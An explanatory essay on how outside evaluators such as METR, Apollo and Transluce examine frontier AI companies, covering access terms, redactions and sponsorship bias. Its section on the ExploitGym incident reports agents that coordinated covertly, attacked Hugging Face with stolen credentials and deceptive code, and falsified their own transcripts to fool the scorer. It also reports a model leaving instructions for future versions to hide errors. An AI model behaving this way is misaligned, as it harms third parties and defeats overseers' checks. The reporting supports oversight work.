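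This was an improvement on a veto, but the companies kept considerable power. Any of them could have left without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. This is a version of the file-drawer problem, since a company has the most reason to leave when its evidence looks bad. The companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted these changes only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

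METR says it accepted this because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this dependence affected the design of the process and some smaller decisions. It challenged redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was hard to defend and not very relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these decisions may have been sensible, but they all favour the companies, and an outsider cannot estimate their combined effect.

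METR still considers the extra access worthwhile. It tells its supporters in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was a harder test of what outsiders can learn from transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The task was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the target programs. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn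 how the test's scoring program worked.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let three researchers into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had planned to stay for two days but returned twice and spent six days there in total. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

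OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The questions concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. METR was not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

#### Finding out what was missing

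On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the attack. It also provided 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR used the message board to check whether it had all the transcripts it needed. It drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 were about the attack, but it could trace only three of those 15 (20%) to an agent whose transcript it had. With so small a sample, the true share could have been anywhere between about 4% and 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board, and gave the researchers 1,196 of them on the third visit. Some were already in the first set, and the combined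 total was about 1,300.

METR drew another 100 messages and matched 99 to an agent in the new set. It believes these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is probably right, although the sample alone would also be consistent with a figure just under 95%. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that the transcripts it had covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

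METR was lucky to have a second set of records to compare with the first. In most evaluations the agents don't leave a message board behind, and an evaluator who receives 285 transcripts has no easy way to discover that another thousand exist.

The fuller data changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had obtained the hidden text, so they looked for ways to fake them. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These cases were small, obvious tests, and METR cannot rule out subtler forgeries, which would be hard to see in a transcript.

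The message board may not be fully reliable either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages much.

#### Reading with AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the three researchers had the full set for only two days. If each of them had read for ten hours a day, they would have had less than three minutes per transcript, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

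The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Their accounts also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description to Hugging Face. The AI reader's account did not make the deception clear. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, wrote that the first might have made it sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the action. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

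There was also a possible conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident it would have caught them. It is less sure of its conclusions here than in simpler incidents where people can read the records themselves. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI readers.

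#### The limits of a visit

METR's researchers could not take the transcripts out of OpenAI's offices, so they could not check some details of the report later. The report describes an agent that agreed to sacrifice its own task so that other agents could learn from the result. METR added this episode after leaving the offices and could not confirm that the agent had actually sacrificed its task. METR could also no longer identify which agent had written the reasoning it quoted from another episode.

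OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what METR notes in the text. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after hearing from OpenAI. It says it knew throughout that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its judgement while editing.

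Critics thought the terms were too narrow. The Indian Express notes that METR studied roughly one week of a two-month episode. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered the whole period in less depth. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that a real investigation would need the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism about independence is fair, since OpenAI chose the dates and controlled the redactions. But OpenAI also gave METR a thousand more transcripts after METR showed that the first set was incomplete, which made the report much better.

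### The access METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had set out what it thought such an investigation needed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. It also wanted them to have complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked, and to be able to interview staff. They should be able to search the training data with AI tools, for example to find out how often the model had done similar things before. For a deeper investigation, the company could retrain a model without certain data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

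In August, METR got nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the attack. The role of training was outside METR's scope, so it could describe what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but not explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do this. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI's fixes will work needs that explanation most.

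### How access, information and time varied

External evaluations differ in how much the evaluator can do with the model, how much other information the company shares and how long the work lasts. METR's projects show that these don't necessarily increase together.

| Project | Access to models | Other information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tests | Early versions, no fine-tuning | Little | Not stated |
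| Review on Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | METR relied on its earlier tests | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one interview | About ten weeks |
| Review on Opus 4.6 (2026) | METR relied mostly on its earlier tests | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | About three weeks |
| Frontier Risk Report (2026) | Top internal models with raw reasoning traces | Non-public facts about capabilities, use and monitoring | Four-week assessment window |
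| Hugging Face investigation (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews | Six days on site |

METR had the least time to read transcripts in the project where it received the most of them. Its longest review lasted ten weeks, but METR worked mostly from Anthropic's report and the company's answers to questions. A statement that an evaluator "had access" to a model could refer to any of the arrangements in the table.

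The Hugging Face investigation also shows that an evaluator may have to keep negotiating for records during its work. On 3 August, METR asked for a broader set of records and offered to publish without them if it could explain what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that collecting the records would take substantial extra time, but it provided most of them within two weeks. If METR had published its first draft, the report would have missed the falsified transcripts.

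## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Within weeks of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more lasting arrangements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies in an essay of 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work, and on 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations.

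Embedded evaluators are organizations whose staff temporarily work inside a company's offices or systems. Their agreements with the company determine what they can see, whom they can question and what they can publish.

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, a more efficient training method would be valuable to a rival, but an evaluator would also need to know about it to estimate how soon more dangerous models might arrive. Another person said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

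### The standard METR set

METR published its own terms in *Our approach to risk assessment* on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Under this approach, METR can say whether a company removed anything from a report and whether any finding depends significantly on the removed material.

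METR treats openness about the evidence itself as a further standard. A report meets it if readers can assess the evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and reach their own conclusions. A heavily redacted report can therefore fail this standard even if it is honest about its redactions.

According to Mother Jones, METR also said that evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. This would include training code.

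### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

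METR is the only evaluator in the third and highest tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge these in public as long as METR does not reveal the redacted information.

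Accounts differ on how the agreement treats customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Reuters lists them as things METR may not see, while UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists them as things Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR could still use architecture details it can't publish to reach its conclusions, but if it can't see them, it may not know what it has missed.

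Evaluators in the second tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. For now, Anthropic could in principle block an unfavourable review from SecureBio, but not an unfavourable METR report on its other practices.

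### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. Each assessor gets only what its agreed topic requires.

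**Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could work covertly against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
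- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first claim is worth checking. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will be able to examine the results of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It will see the rewards and the available reasoning traces, and can question partly trained versions of the model. With this access, Apollo could look for cases in which OpenAI's training rewarded concealment.

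Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods. This limit matters most for the third claim. If Apollo finds no attempted subversion in, say, two models over three months, that is little evidence about a third model or an earlier month. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess.

**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts from training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. Within these limits, METR chooses what to investigate and which experiments to do. It could find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.

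This gives METR part of what it lacked in the Hugging Face investigation, which did not cover the role of training. The largest run is also a reasonable place to start, but one run cannot show how common a problem is across OpenAI's models or whether the company's training methods repeatedly produce it. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The two have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

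**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, for six weeks from early December. They can also read unsummarised reasoning traces, a large number of old transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Of the four pilots, this one most directly concerns the quality of the evaluations behind OpenAI's system cards.

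**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not primarily a check on OpenAI.

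### The main terms compared

The published terms are most detailed for three of the agreements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data visible | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Code, training data, test results and monitoring records for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many old transcripts, safety documents |
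| Staff available for interview | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October; Anthropic compares it to permanent inspectors in banks | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Redaction right | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
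| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to say whether they are justified | Yes, and to explain how they affect the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Dispute procedure | METR can challenge redactions in public | Apollo can report a refusal to confirm information and explain its effect | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's safety committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

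Apollo and Transluce's publication terms are closer to Anthropic's second tier than to its first, because OpenAI can remove evidence but has no general right to reject their conclusions. Both organizations have much narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but would be hard for outsiders to enforce, because OpenAI may still withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it is technically infeasible. For example, if a training method gave OpenAI an advantage but also encouraged models to deceive, OpenAI could withhold the details to protect its intellectual property, and outsiders could not tell whether it also wanted to hide the deception.

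Transluce has the right to ask for more access as it works, and it will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will then know about gaps in what Transluce saw as well as gaps in what it published.

### What employees say, and who must confirm it

Apollo cannot freely publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees. It must either establish the information independently or obtain an attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

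Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in September. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's logs, and if it found one, it would not need an attestation. If the logs were outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could perhaps report that OpenAI had declined to confirm information about its monitoring, but not that the system had been off.

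One good reason for a rule like this is that the engineer might be wrong or repeating a rumour. Another is that a formal statement commits the company, unlike a chat in the canteen, and OpenAI would have trouble explaining a false statement later.

However, OpenAI decides whether to confirm facts that may embarrass it. Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only five people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. Employees who expect this may say less.

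Under a related rule, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore cannot discuss a serious complaint about OpenAI with Apollo in confidence. This falls well short of the private interviews in METR's standard.

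### Results that only the board will see

Transluce may test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. Its public report will cover only released models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work, will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

The restriction matters because companies often use their most capable models internally before selling them, and never sell some of them. An unreleased model ran nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in a comparable model, it could tell the committee but not the public. It might accurately report in public that the tests work well on released models, and readers could easily take this as reassurance about all the company's models.

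The unredacted copy still has some value because OpenAI's managers cannot keep a bad result from the committee, and Transluce can raise a problem with committee members directly. The committee then decides whether to act, and the public may never learn what it read.

### METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the best evidence so far of how such publication terms work in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because dangerous abilities could appear with little warning if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors.

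According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

This project began before the embedded programme, and Anthropic regards the two as separate. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November report, but it has promised to limit redactions to narrow categories in METR's embedded work. The report is therefore a good test of the right to disclose redactions, but it cannot show how Anthropic will apply the narrower rule.

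#### The findings

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

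METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further within a year, though its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

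METR also drew on what employees said. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is hard to reconcile with a mere doubling in the pace of progress unless people overestimate their productivity or other things, such as waiting for experiments, hold up the research, both of which seem likely.

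#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the public version, which also included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and quoted Anthropic's explanation that the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

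Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worries METR.

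The argument about danger is reasonable, and an outsider can't rule it out. It also favours Anthropic's commercial interests, which McCandlish gives as his other reason. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

METR could still publish a conclusion that Anthropic might not have liked. On the same day, it released METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration.

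METR could compare Anthropic's public report with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader of the private version would have been much less sure that the speedup was below 2.

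### What readers can and cannot conclude from the report

Readers can be fairly confident that the headline conclusion is METR's own. METR took no payment for the work beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that Anthropic had removed evidence. McCandlish says that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions and that many of them match his. His agreement makes it less likely that METR misread the data, but it is only weak confirmation because he and METR relied on much of the same internal information.

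The published evidence is also an unrepresentative sample of what METR saw, because Anthropic removed what might help a competitor. Readers therefore learn more about how fast the models are improving than about why. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is missing, and thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR had more evidence than was published, so its findings may be better supported than they look. However, METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about parts of it.

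The 80% figure matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Rodriguez says the company's threshold is reached when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. If the threshold counts only the speed-up that AI causes, the overall pace of progress alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached it.

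Suppose METR means that AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the old rate, which is 1. If r is the current rate, the rate without AI would be 1 + 0.2(r − 1). Dividing r by this gives the speed-up from AI:

| Current rate | Rate without AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

By this measure, AI would have doubled the pace at the upper figure but not quite at METR's central estimate. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads Anthropic's policy differently and thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi. Settling the question would require Anthropic's exact definition and the evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic has redacted most of that evidence.

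Readers also cannot reproduce the estimate of the overall pace, because it depends partly on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone using only public models could argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

How much a reader should believe the redacted findings therefore depends mostly on how much they trust METR. A reader might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that AI causes most of the acceleration. If METR would report this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, the report should raise the reader's estimate to about 63%. If another reader with the same starting estimate thinks METR is less reliable and puts those figures at 60% and 40%, the estimate rises only to 39%. Without access to the evidence, the two readers can only argue about METR's reliability.

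*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report on uncutnews.ch, includes the report's list of possible errors. METR might have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, or by relying on an index that favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. It might have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates had recently risen again. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could check these judgements without Anthropic having to publish that evidence.

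Disclosing redactions is still useful, since readers of the Anthropic report at least know that most of the best evidence is missing. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research could publish only a broad summary of their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

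### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Critics of OpenAI's pilots compared them with Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where they might find problems they had not thought to ask about. thezvi welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices.

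Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and kept the final say over much of what they investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its description of the terms largely agrees with what the assessors have published.

The strongest criticism came from three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

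According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders who don't know what the three shared cannot judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. The three may resent the company, but they know more than most people about how it treats evaluators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious with assessors, especially when the rules are unclear about what they can say.

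OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In the statement that Boise State Public Radio carried, it added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord, which it signed in September.

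OpenAI's description of the access as deep is partly fair. Apollo will see training data and rewards that outsiders almost never see, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. But Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so a lack of industry standards does not explain the difference.

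The pilots could still lead to something closer to the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details. It would include more models, give deeper access to the alignment tests, and cover how the results of those tests influence decisions to release a model.

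## Who pays for and selects outside researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside the companies, and they will decide whom to invite back. These evaluators can report every fact accurately and still give readers too favourable a picture, because the company influences which facts they look for and they may hesitate to state them bluntly.

### Bias without false statements

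A company can influence both the scope and the timing of an outside review. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, could not cover the role of training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that if reviews happen at the developer's discretion, it may commission them when it expects good results rather than when scrutiny is most needed.

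A company can also change the published average by choosing which honest evaluators to rehire. If five evaluators put the chance that a model could help build a weapon at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, their average is 30%. If the company rehires only the two with the lowest estimates, the published average falls to 15%, although nobody has changed their mind.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If an agency refused to give the top rating, the bank went to another that would, so agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient.

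Evaluators may also fear losing access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Only a few companies can offer an evaluator the next frontier model to study. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports talks about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but make each team more dependent on a single company.

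Time pressure can have the same effect. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, although the evaluators' own standard says that at least 20 are often necessary. It narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Testers in a hurry are more likely to miss a dangerous ability that takes skill to draw out, and anything they find after the release comes too late to prevent it.

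Softer wording is the hardest of these effects to detect. METR has admitted that concern about discouraging other companies influenced its editing of the Hugging Face report, but readers can't compare it with the version METR would have written without that concern. In medicine, researchers can at least check whether a trial's conclusions match its results.

### Evidence from drug trials

The best measurements of sponsorship bias come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors, combined earlier papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

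They reported most of their findings as risk ratios. Here, a risk ratio is the share of company-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
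| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 other studies found in favour of a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The fourth row comes closest to measuring softer wording. It shows that conclusions matched the results less often in company-sponsored studies.

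Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping patients and staff from knowing who got which treatment). Lundh and his co-authors concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard quality checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways they suggested this could happen, including how the question is framed, how the study is designed and analysed, and "spin" in the conclusions. For instance, a company could run a well-conducted trial that compares its new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

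But the review compared studies that companies and others had chosen to run, so some of the difference may arise because companies fund products that already look promising, not because of bias. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that almost nothing can be concluded from it. The reviewers could not combine the 19 papers on the size of treatment effects, so the review shows how often results favoured the sponsor but not how much the sponsor's studies exaggerated the effects.

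Sponsors also handle the data. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. In just one trial, academic authors entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor.

A similar review of AI evaluations would be difficult. Most drug trial reports list their funders, and many trials in the same field are alike enough to compare. AI evaluators disclose their funding less consistently, and for almost all models and benchmarks only one organisation has published a result. The drug evidence is a good reason to expect some bias in developers' favour, but the 27% figure can't be used to estimate its size in AI.

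### Fees, free computing and shared business

AI evaluators have made quite different financial arrangements with developers:

| Evaluator | Money from the developer | Other support | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, by its own account | Free use of models | Shares a research centre with some AI company staff; some close personal relationships |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None | Computing, devices and temporary workspace | OpenAI approves the embedded staff |
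| SecureBio | Covers costs in some engagements | Early access to models | Discloses conflicts for each assessment |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Direct funding | Access comparable to an employee's | Runs a joint business group with Anthropic |

Free computing is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee if the evaluator uses it only for the test. But the conflict grows if the evaluator comes to rely on such help for its other research, as METR could with its free use of OpenAI's models, because losing the help would hurt that research.

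OpenAI also has influence through its approval of staff. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want such checks before giving visitors access to its systems, but it could define "conflict" broadly enough to exclude a known critic.

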